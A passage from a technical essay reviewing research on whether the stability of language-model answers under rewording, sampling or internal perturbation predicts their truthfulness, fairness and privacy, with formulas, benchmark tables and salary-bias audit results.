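The closest published parallel comes from image recognition. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, and counted how often the two networks gave a new image different labels. The disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but it was close to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, networks with different training data and starting points had an error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. When only the order of the training data differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

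Jiang and colleagues prove that this equality follows from calibration. Predictions are calibrated if labels that get 90% of the votes are right 90% of the time, labels that get 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on.

If a model's answers are calibrated, consistent errors are rare enough that questions with steadier answers have higher average accuracy. Among yes-or-no questions on which the answers split 90 to 10, the majority answer is right on 90% of them, where p = 0.9, and wrong on the other 10%, where p = 0.1. Average accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is also the agreement rate given by the agreement formula. For questions that split 60 to 40, both figures are 0.52.

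The theorem applies to any probabilistic classifier, so it would also cover a language model's answers to random rewordings if those answers were calibrated. That is hard to verify. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the right labels, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when a warning would be most useful. In one of their examples, label A is right 70% of the time but a model predicts it only 20% of the time, so two predictions agree 68% of the time but only 38% of predictions are right.

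Even where the equality holds, it holds only on average. The networks' error rate was higher than their disagreement rate on many images and lower on many others, and these differences cancelled out over the whole collection. Agreement can therefore give a good estimate of a model's overall accuracy and still mislead a user about a particular answer.

### For fairness, it matters which words change

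A common definition of fairness is itself a kind of stability. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race, X the other known facts about the person, and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative group a′:

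P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means that the attribute is set to the given value, and that everything the attribute influences changes with it.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) adapted this idea to text. Its test swaps identity words and requires the output to change by no more than a chosen amount. A classifier trained to detect toxic comments failed the test, giving "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Garg and colleagues treated this as a robustness problem and added a training penalty for differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and swapped versions. The penalty reduced the unfairness without significantly harming accuracy.

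Invariance to swapped demographic terms is a form of fairness by definition, but invariance to typos is not. A model that recommends a salary of $100,000 for a man and $90,000 for an otherwise identical woman, however the prompt is worded, is robust to typos but unfair. If another model's recommendations jumped by $10,000 with every typo, but by the same amount for both sexes, it would be fair despite being fragile.

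The best argument for a connection relies on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. If no small edit could change a model's output much, then swapping one identity word couldn't either. But a robustness test that uses only typos and synonyms can't show that identity words have little effect, because it never changes them. The toxicity classifier learned to react to "gay" because the word often appeared in comments labelled toxic, and a misspelling elsewhere in the sentence would leave the word unchanged.

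Word swaps can also miss unfairness. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer's formula doesn't use race, so changing a customer's recorded race doesn't change the price, but the group still pays more. A language model could likewise ignore a person's stated race but react to a name or neighbourhood.

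A fuller test would change those details too, but someone has to decide which ones. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. For example, if a tester changes a woman's CV into a man's, it isn't obvious whether a career break for childcare should stay.

The definition of fairness also affects what a correlation with robustness would mean, and a robustness score could correlate with one fairness score but not another. Kusner and colleagues point out that their definition ignores the quality of the predictions, so a model that recommends the same salary to everyone passes. Garg and colleagues note that a text classifier can pass the word-swap test and completely fail a test that compares error rates between groups, or the reverse. By contrast, *Counterfactual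 Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the original definition is nearly equivalent to a group measure that requires every group to get each decision at the same rate.

### Memorised secrets and differential privacy

A model can be as stable when it leaks a memorised phone number as when it refuses to disclose it. A model that refuses in 90% of wordings has the same agreement, 0.82, as one that leaks the number in 90% of wordings. Token-level measures may even score the leak as more stable, because a phone number has only one correct sequence of digits, while a refusal can be phrased in many ways.

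Privacy also requires more consistency than truthfulness does, because a single leak is enough to expose private information. If a model refuses 90% of the time and an attacker tries ten independent rewordings, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Good privacy therefore requires a refusal rate close to 100%, and a model with that rate will consistently refuse across rewordings.

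Testing random rewordings may also miss the dangerous ones. Gan and colleagues describe a theoretical result that applies when training has made a behaviour rare but not impossible. Under the theory's assumptions, some adversarial prompt can trigger the behaviour with a probability that approaches one as the prompt gets longer.

Differential privacy, the best-known formal definition of privacy, also concerns stability, but of a different kind. The definition dates from 2006, and Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the journal version. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let x and x′ be two datasets, one of which contains one additional person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs:

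Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A common variant adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, which allows a slight chance that the guarantee fails.

For a language model, M is usually the training process and x is the training data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the dominant method, which limits how much each training example can change the model and adds random noise at each step. Suppose a model trained without Alice's record would give her phone number in response to some prompt with probability one in a million. At ε = 1, adding her record can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million.

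The definition of differential privacy resembles that of token-level robustness, because both require that a small change to an input changes the output probabilities only slightly. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the guarantee in almost these words. But in differential privacy, the input that changes is the training data, not the prompt. A differentially private model can therefore answer two wordings of a question quite differently, and a model that is unaffected by typos can have memorised phone numbers from its training data.

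Differential privacy does protect against rewording in one respect. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains that further processing of a private output cannot weaken the guarantee. So once the model itself is private, the limit on the influence of Alice's record applies to every prompt an attacker might try.

The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in several records. If Alice's number is in ten documents and each counts as a separate record, the permitted increase is a factor of e^(10ε), or about 22,000 at ε = 1. A probability of one in a million could then rise to about 2%.

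This kind of training may also conflict with truthfulness. It treats a fact that appears in a single document much like a personal secret, so limiting the influence of secrets will tend to limit the influence of such facts too. The title of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* suggests such a conflict, since "hallucination" is the usual term for plausible but false output.

### Shared causes

The strongest argument that stability, truthfulness, fairness and privacy go together is that some other factor improves all four. The most likely factors are capability, well-learned knowledge and consistent training.

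Capability should help with truthfulness. Gan and colleagues cite research in which the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its size. But a model that can store more facts can also store more personal data, such as phone numbers. The survey reports that memorisation is likely to get worse as models grow, unless developers prevent it. Larger models may therefore have more personal data to leak. Whether they leak it will depend on how well their developers have trained them to refuse requests for it.

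Stable answers may tend to be true because they reflect knowledge the model has learned well. If a fact appears thousands of times in the training data, in many phrasings, the model should still give it when the question is reworded. But popular misconceptions and stereotypes also appear thousands of times. Gan and colleagues describe experiments in which repeated text was a key driver of the memorisation behind privacy leaks, and removing duplicates from the training data reduced the risk. Stability may therefore show how often something appeared in the training data, which is a good guide to truth on well-documented subjects, a poor guide to fairness, and possibly a warning sign for privacy.

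A related argument is that fragile and biased answers both come from shortcuts. *Robustness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that treats words such as "no" and "never" as signs that two sentences contradict each other. A model that understood the sentences would depend less on their wording and perhaps less on stereotypes. But shortcuts can be very stable. The toxicity classifier would react to "gay" in any rewording that kept the word.

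Consistent training is the most promising explanation for why stability and trustworthiness might go together, because a developer can apply it to every dimension of trustworthiness. Training a model to refuse requests for private data in many different wordings would improve both stability and privacy. Including prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention would also improve fairness.

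Training for consistency alone is less reliable. Suppose it makes a model give its most common answer every time. If the model had an 80% chance of being right on each of 70 yes-or-no questions and a 20% chance on each of another 30, its accuracy rises from 62% to 70%. If it had an 80% chance on 40 questions and a 20% chance on the other 60, its accuracy falls from 44% to 40%. In both cases agreement rises from 0.68 to 1. Consistency training therefore raises accuracy when the model's most common answer is right on enough questions and lowers it when it isn't. Experiments that alter models show whether real training methods have such trade-offs.

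### When a small change should change the answer

A model can also be too stable. Mary I of England was Catholic and Mary II was Protestant, so adding a single letter to a question about Mary I's religion changes the right answer. Changing "doctor" to "employer" in a request to send someone a patient's test results should change the answer from yes to no. In work on fairness, Garg and colleagues note that a toxicity classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. They warn that requiring equal scores for such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group.

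A limit on accuracy that mirrors the earlier one applies to pairs of prompts whose right answers differ. If a model gives both prompts in a pair the same answer, at most one answer is right, so a model that does this for a fraction s of the pairs has a mean accuracy of at most 1 − s/2 across all the pairs. For example, a model that answers "Catholic" to every question about religion would appear perfectly stable under paraphrasing, but its accuracy on these pairs could not exceed 50%.

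Researchers first found this problem in image classifiers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to many relevant ones. They traced part of the problem to the standard training objective, which doesn't encourage a network to use all the relevant features.

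Training for robustness can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to ignore all changes below a certain size were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that their predictions would not change if an image was altered within a given distance. Some changes within that distance led human labellers to assign the image to a different class, so the classifier's unchanged prediction was wrong.

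The same problem can arise in language models when a test treats any small enough edit to a prompt as harmless. If the limit allows "Mary I" to be changed to "Mary II", a model that never changes its answer within the limit must get one of them wrong. A fair test therefore needs some pairs of prompts with the same right answer and some with different right answers.

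## Tests on single answers: stability and truth

Only experiments can show how often a model's stable answers are right. Few of the available experiments reword the question. Some add meaningless characters to it, some ask it several times at a temperature above zero, and others disturb the model's internal state. All of them are relevant to the claim about single answers, but most test truthfulness, and many use a substitute for changing the prompt.

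### Invisible characters and human ratings

In 2024 Kersting and colleagues compared the stability of answers with human ratings of their quality. They measured stability with anharmonicity, or γ, which is the gap between a function's value at a point and the average of its values around that point. For a harmonic function, this gap is zero.

To apply this to a language model, they set the temperature to zero and compared the embedding of the original answer, e₀, with those of the answers to the ten perturbed prompts, e₁ to e₁₀. Each perturbed prompt had one to three random invisible characters at the end. The measure is then:

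γ = sin(angle between e₀ and the average of e₁ to e₁₀)

γ measures the stability of a single answer. It averages the ten answers before comparing them with the original, so differences in opposite directions can partly cancel out. GPT-4's answer to 2+2 never changed, so its γ is 0. Its answer about Mary, Queen of Scots, which sometimes lost an "a", has a γ of 0.044. The algebra problem with seven different wrong answers has a γ of 0.151, an angle of about 9 degrees.

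The experiment tested ten models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0, Smaug-72B, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and MPT-7B. Each model answered 100 questions each from WebQA (trivia), ProgrammingQA (coding) and TruthfulQA (commonsense questions, many of which invite a popular misconception). Four annotators rated the answers from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and relevance or, for coding questions, for whether the code worked.

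In 23 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, answers with a γ below 0.05 had a higher average rating than the model's answers as a whole. The average gain was about 0.2 points on WebQA and ProgrammingQA and about 0.25 on TruthfulQA, even though stable misconceptions could have reversed the pattern there. The lines Kersting and colleagues fitted to the ratings also sloped downwards as γ rose. These slopes show how quickly the average rating falls, but individual answers can lie far from the lines.

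These gains are modest, and only about eight of the 23 are more than twice the combined uncertainty of the two averages, partly because some models had few answers below 0.05. Strong models also had little room to improve. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 on all its WebQA answers and 4.63 on the steadiest ones.

High values of γ are harder to interpret. GPT-4's answers about what the engineer Martin Cooper was doing now contained different information but were all legitimate, and γ was 0.268. When asked which films Angelina Jolie had directed, GPT-4 wrongly included *The One and Only Ivan*, and γ was 0.257. No threshold on γ would accept the true answers about Cooper and reject the false one about Jolie. Claude's answers also tended to vary more than other models' answers without being worse.

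A γ of zero can be misleading too. When asked for the last name of a billionaire businessman and former mayor named Bill, who had worked in technology and had three children, ChatGPT answered "Gates" every time, but the right answer was Haslam. Kersting and colleagues attribute the error to biased training data, and they expect stability to indicate truth only as far as the training data does.

They also searched for characters that raised γ, this time using characters that could carry some meaning. When first asked about the "nine quarks" of particle physics, ChatGPT corrected the number to six, and γ was 0.083. After one step of the search, it accepted the false number, and γ was 0.137. This suggests that new errors can appear as instability rises within one topic, but we can't tell from two or three hand-picked examples how often this happens.

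### What the area under the ROC curve measures

Most later studies report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. Suppose a user accepts only answers whose stability is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold means accepting more right answers but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

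For example, suppose three right answers have stability scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer is steadier in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 would mean perfect separation, random scores would give about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to be steadier.

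AUROC doesn't measure how truthful a model is overall. If the model gave ten wrong answers at 0.7 and ten at 0.3, instead of one of each, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but accuracy would fall from 60% to 13%. A user who believed every answer scoring above 0.5 would be right two times in twelve instead of two times in three. Halving every stability score would also leave the AUROC unchanged. AUROC can therefore test the answer version of the claim but not the model version.

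### Asking the same question several times

Many error detectors work by sampling several answers to an unchanged prompt. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, measures how well the samples agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in the same year, first groups the samples by meaning, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, then:

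semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

If eight of ten answers mean that Mary was Catholic and two mean that she was Protestant, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, however each answer is worded. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt should reveal some of the same fragility as changing the prompt. If a model is almost evenly split between two answers, its answer will often vary between samples, and a small change in the prompt could easily reverse which answer is more likely. But sampling can miss sensitivity to wording, because a model may give nearly all the probability to one answer under one wording and to a different answer under another.

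More recent methods build on semantic entropy. *SeSE* (2025) arranges meanings in a hierarchy to account for how closely they are related, and proves that semantic entropy is a special case of its measure.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, compared semantic entropy with perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. They used three models and four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ. They also introduced a detector of their own, HaMI, which learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Averaged over the four sets, the AUROC values were:

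| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | HaMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy beat perplexity in all 12 combinations of model and question set. This is good evidence that, on factual questions, answers whose meaning stays the same across samples are more often true, and that token probability is a weaker guide to truth. The comparison isn't quite even, since semantic entropy required several samples and used GPT-3.5 to judge which answers were equivalent.

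### How much token probabilities add

HaMI detects errors by scoring each token of an answer from the model's hidden state at that token. It rates the whole answer by its highest-scoring tokens, since an error often lies in one name or date. Niu and colleagues tested whether scaling the hidden states by different measures of uncertainty improved detection. Across two models and two question sets, scaling by token probabilities changed the AUROC by between −0.001 and +0.012, while scaling by semantic consistency raised it by 0.020 to 0.043.

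Token probabilities still carry some information about truth, because perplexity alone did better than chance. The hidden states probably contain much of that information already, since the model computes its token probabilities from them. Scaling the states is also a crude way to combine the two.

A better choice of token can make a large difference. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token that carries the content of the answer, such as "Catholic" in "Mary was Catholic". They take the K most probable tokens at that position and define:

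first-token confidence = 1 − (entropy of the K probabilities ÷ largest possible entropy)

With three candidates, probabilities of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) give a confidence of 0.86, and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give 0.27. In tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the question sets PopQA and TriviaQA, this confidence measure matched or slightly beat a semantic consistency check that needed ten extra samples. The two measures were moderately to strongly correlated, and combining them helped little.

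The result seems to conflict with Niu's, but the measures differ. Perplexity averages over every token, including predictable ones such as "was", while Gabriel and Wang use the position where the model commits to an answer. Their questions also have short answers, and they caution that the measure is of limited use for long answers and for falsehoods the model produces with high confidence.

*Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) proposes a method that compares several samples position by position and flags a token when the variance of the log-probabilities at its position exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. This comparison has the alignment problem described earlier, so the variance may reflect grammar instead of uncertainty about a fact.

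### Disturbing the internal state

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) describes CCPS, a method that comes closer to testing whether the prediction itself is robust. CCPS takes the final hidden state that produces each token of an answer and finds the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest. It moves the state along that direction in five equal steps and recomputes the token probabilities after each one. A small classifier then uses the results to predict whether the answer is correct.

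One of the classifier's inputs is the distance at which a different token becomes the most probable. Larger distances consistently made the classifier more likely to predict a correct answer, which fits the answer version of the claim. A large remaining lead for the top token after the disturbance had the same effect.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B on exam questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The main results compare CCPS with two other trained methods. LitCab learns an adjustment to the model's token scores, and Calibration Tuning trains the model to judge its own answers. These are the AUROC values for multiple-choice MMLU questions:

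| Model | LitCab | Calibration Tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.816 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.782 | 0.565 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.672 | 0.516 | 0.828 |

Across all the tests, CCPS improved AUROC by an average of 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. It also reduced calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, by about 55%. The advantage was less consistent when models wrote their own answers instead of choosing a letter, and Calibration Tuning had a higher AUROC than CCPS for the two smaller models in that setting.

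These gains are over other trained methods, so they don't show how much CCPS improves on plain token probability. They don't show how much the disturbance itself helps either, because the classifier also receives the original probabilities and their entropy, which was one of its most important inputs. Even the distance needed to change the top token partly repeats the information in those probabilities. It depends on the token's original lead and how quickly the movement erodes it, so a token with a large lead will tend to look robust.

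The disturbance also differs from anything a user would cause. A typo can move the hidden state in any direction, perhaps only slightly, while CCPS always pushes it away from the chosen token. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that CCPS's confidence scores could be less reliable for some demographic groups if the underlying model is biased, so a good signal for truth could still be unfair.

### Raising the temperature

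The Factual Robustness Score changes how the software picks tokens and leaves the prompt alone. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, first collected 1,000 questions per model and question set that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They then raised the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 2.0 and sampled ten answers at each step. The breaking temperature, t, is the lowest at which fewer than half of the answers are correct. If H is the average entropy of the original answer's tokens, scaled to run from 0 to 1, then the basic version of the score is:

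f = (1 − H) × (t + 1) − H ÷ (t + 1)

score = (f + 1) ÷ (f + 2)

An answer with H = 0.1 that breaks at temperature 1.4 has an f of 2.12 and a score of 0.76. An answer with H = 0.5 that breaks at temperature 0.6 scores 0.60. Answers that have not broken by temperature 2.0 automatically score 1.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.855 |
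| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.935 |

An answer that breaks can score at most 0.8, so Qwen-14B's average score implies that at least two-thirds of its answers never broke. The smaller Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some tests. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones in the same family, but Qwen-3B scored higher than Llama-8B.

Fastowski and colleagues started only with correct answers, so their experiment can't show that robust answers are more often true. Testing that claim would require confident wrong answers, which they deliberately excluded. A wrong answer such as "Gates" might be just as stable at a high temperature as a correct one.

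A high breaking temperature also does not show that an answer would stay the same if the question were reworded. For a single-token answer, the effect of temperature depends only on the original probabilities. If "Catholic", "Protestant" and "Anglican" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, "Catholic" will have a probability of 0.52 at temperature 2, however the model would respond to a reworded question. Answer length also affects the breaking temperature. Numerical answers were the most robust and people's names the least, which may be because names usually have more tokens and so more chances to go wrong.

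Changing the sampling settings can also alter models' answers considerably while hardly affecting how the models rank. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 deployed models on 1,849 questions under 37 alternative settings. Changes in accuracy ranged from −15.7 to +9.3 percentage points, but the average rank correlation was 0.95.

### Errors that stay the same

Consistency checks can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer at temperature zero and all 15 samples taken at temperature 0.5 have the same meaning as that answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA.

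Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This means that a growing share of the remaining errors is invisible to consistency checks. It doesn't follow that steady answers become less reliable, as an invented example with 1,000 questions shows:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | 400 | 750 |
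| Steady and wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Unsteady and right | 250 | 100 |
| Unsteady and wrong | 300 | 100 |

The share of errors that are steady rises from 14% in the smaller model to 33% in the larger one, so looking for unstable answers finds a smaller share of the larger model's errors. But a steady answer from the larger model is slightly more likely to be right (94%, compared with 89% for the smaller model). Whether these trends continue in the much stronger models of 2026 is an open question.

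Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of detector separated right answers from each type of error. The AUROC ranges below cover four models and both question sets:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
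| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Tan and colleagues selected self-consistent errors for having no variation in meaning, so semantic entropy was bound to detect them poorly. Correct answers do sometimes vary in meaning, which can push its AUROC below 0.5. The results for the other detectors are more informative because the selection didn't use their scores. Token probability lost most of its ability to detect these errors, so models usually assign high probability to the tokens of a repeated error. The hidden states still held some information useful for detection.

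Comparing models may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If most of these errors were popular misconceptions, more of them should appear in both models, although the larger Llama model may have answered more of the questions correctly. Adding a second model's hidden states to a detector improved its detection of these errors in every test. Their causes remain unclear, but Tan and colleagues suggest both misconceptions in the training data and biases introduced by later training.

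Two related papers measured confident errors on questions to which the model knew the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of a Mistral model's false answers in one setting exceeded the threshold for high certainty. *HACK* (2025) found proportions from 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompts and the measure of certainty. At every threshold tested, correct answers were still more likely than false ones to be highly certain. If the model knows the right answer, a different prompt can presumably bring it out. These errors may therefore not survive rewording, which might expose some that repeated sampling would miss.

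*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) took a catalogue of serious medical mistakes confirmed by clinicians and measured how often models repeated each one when the same situation was described with superficially different clinical details. It also measured how consistently each model applied the medical concept involved, for 440 combinations of model and concept.

Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones repeated more of the known mistakes (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where its mistakes would occur. Neither finding supports the claim that robustness goes together with truthfulness, but a catalogue of known mistakes contains mostly questions that models tend to get wrong. On such questions, the agreement formula predicts that more stable answers are more likely to be wrong. These questions may be a small part of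 what users ask.

Majority voting, which samples several answers and returns the most common one, has the same difficulty with hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning before answering makes errors more concentrated, which would weaken consistency checks in models that reason this way.

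### Familiarity and the stability of beliefs

If stable answers tend to be true because they reflect well-learned knowledge, answers about obscure facts should change more easily than answers about familiar ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from 21 open models in the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

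Each model classified statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" as true, false or neither, then did so again after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists described well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and others described invented ones, such as a city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model first accepted and then stopped calling true.

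| Statements in the list | Median retraction rate, city locations | Median retraction rate, word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, restricted to those true within the fiction | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fictional statements | 0.53 | 0.67 |

A retraction rate of about 0.5 is surprisingly high, given that nothing in the lists contradicted the facts. But adding 100 strange statements is a much larger change than a typo or a paraphrase, and it may lead a model to treat the question as being about an imaginary world. The retraction rates are therefore weak evidence about robustness to ordinary rewording.

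The main comparison also varies how familiar the added statements are, but the well-learned-knowledge explanation is about how familiar the tested facts are. An exploratory analysis of which facts the models retracted gives more relevant evidence. Among the retracted facts, rare or obscure concepts such as "ptomaine" and "nard" were a recurring theme in 15 of the 21 models, and technical terms were one in 12. Another theme was ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, which shares its name with the capital of Peru.

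One would expect this pattern if familiar facts are more stable. It can't show that stable beliefs are more often true, because Dies and colleagues calculated retractions only for true statements.

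## Controlled prompt changes: fairness and privacy

A single response rarely shows whether a model treats people fairly, so researchers compare responses to paired prompts. Both prompts make the same request but differ in one feature, such as the name of the person asking, and researchers check whether the output changes. The method goes back to civil-rights-era investigations of hiring and housing. Ordinary robustness tests use the same design, but the prompts differ by a typo or a rewording.

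A model can pass the robustness test and fail the fairness test. Suppose Greg and Aisha each ask how large a loan to request for the same bakery. A tester tries three versions of the question for each of them and averages many runs to remove chance:

| Version of the question | Greg | Aisha | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $50,000 | $42,000 | $8,000 |
| With a typo | $50,500 | $42,500 | $8,000 |
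| Reworded | $49,500 | $41,500 | $8,000 |

If both tests allow changes of up to 5%, the model passes the robustness test, because the typo and the rewording change each answer by only $500. It fails the fairness test, because changing the name from Greg to Aisha lowers the answer by 16%.

The gap is also the same in every version. If no rewording changes an answer by more than $500, no rewording can change the gap by more than $1,000. Robustness therefore makes bias measurements repeatable, whether the bias is large or zero. If a bias score changes a lot when a tester rewords the questions, and chance doesn't explain the change, then the model's answers are not robust.

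### Salary advice for men and women

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a paired-prompt experiment run in June 2024 on four versions of ChatGPT. Each prompt asked for an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google as a program manager. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns (he, she, they or none given), university and degree subject, and whether the employee or the employer was asking. They sent each of the 7,600 prompts 13 times to each version, for a total of 395,200 queries.

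| Change to the prompt | Effect on the average recommendation |
|---|---|
| "She" to "he", employee asking | About $1,000 higher, significant in all four versions |
| "She" to "he", employer asking | No significant difference in any version |
| No university to Harvard | $7,100 higher |
| No degree subject to history | $12,558 lower |
| Employer asking to employee asking | $4,321 to $22,907 higher, depending on the version |

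The gender gap was about 1% of the salary and was significant only when the employee was asking, so an auditor who tested only the employer's prompt would have found no significant difference between "he" and "she". But the two prompts also conveyed gender differently. The employee's prompt stated the person's pronouns in a separate sentence, while the employer's called the graduate "he" or "she". Both the presence of the pronoun sentence and its content affected the models' answers. The largest gap, $3,936, was between prompts with a they/them sentence and prompts with no pronoun sentence.

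The size of the gap also depends on the statistic used. On the employee's prompt, GPT-4o's median recommendation was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she", but the averages differed by only $809. The models tended to answer in steps of $5,000, so a small shift in probabilities could move the median by a whole step or not at all. In 16 of the 30 pronoun comparisons with a significant difference, the medians were identical. The token flip rate can also exaggerate or miss small shifts in probabilities.

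In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) tested four 2024 models from other developers (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus) and found that bias depended heavily on the task. They first told the models to answer quiz questions as a person of a given sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only two showed a significant difference in accuracy after correction for the number of tests. They then had users with the same characteristics ask what salary to request for jobs in Denver, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant at the usual 5% threshold, when chance would produce about 20. The groups affected included women, people of colour and refugees, who often got lower figures.

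A tester who used only the quiz would have found these models both stable and fair. The results may differ because a quiz question has one right answer, while a salary request has a range of plausible answers, and a persona can influence which one the model gives.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran the most recent of these salary experiments on newer models and found gaps in the same direction. They first sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice in which the user stated their gender. Recommendations averaged $2,408 higher for men. In a second, preregistered study, they conveyed gender only through first names and pronouns and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. All four recommended more for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the largest, at $15,915.

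The gaps in these studies show that bias has not disappeared as models have become more capable. They are larger than in the 2024 experiment, but the studies used different jobs and prompts, so this doesn't show that bias has grown. The direction of the bias also stayed the same when the researchers changed the occupation, the task format and the way the prompt conveyed gender. The bias is robust to these changes, which counts against the idea that consistent advice tends to be fair.

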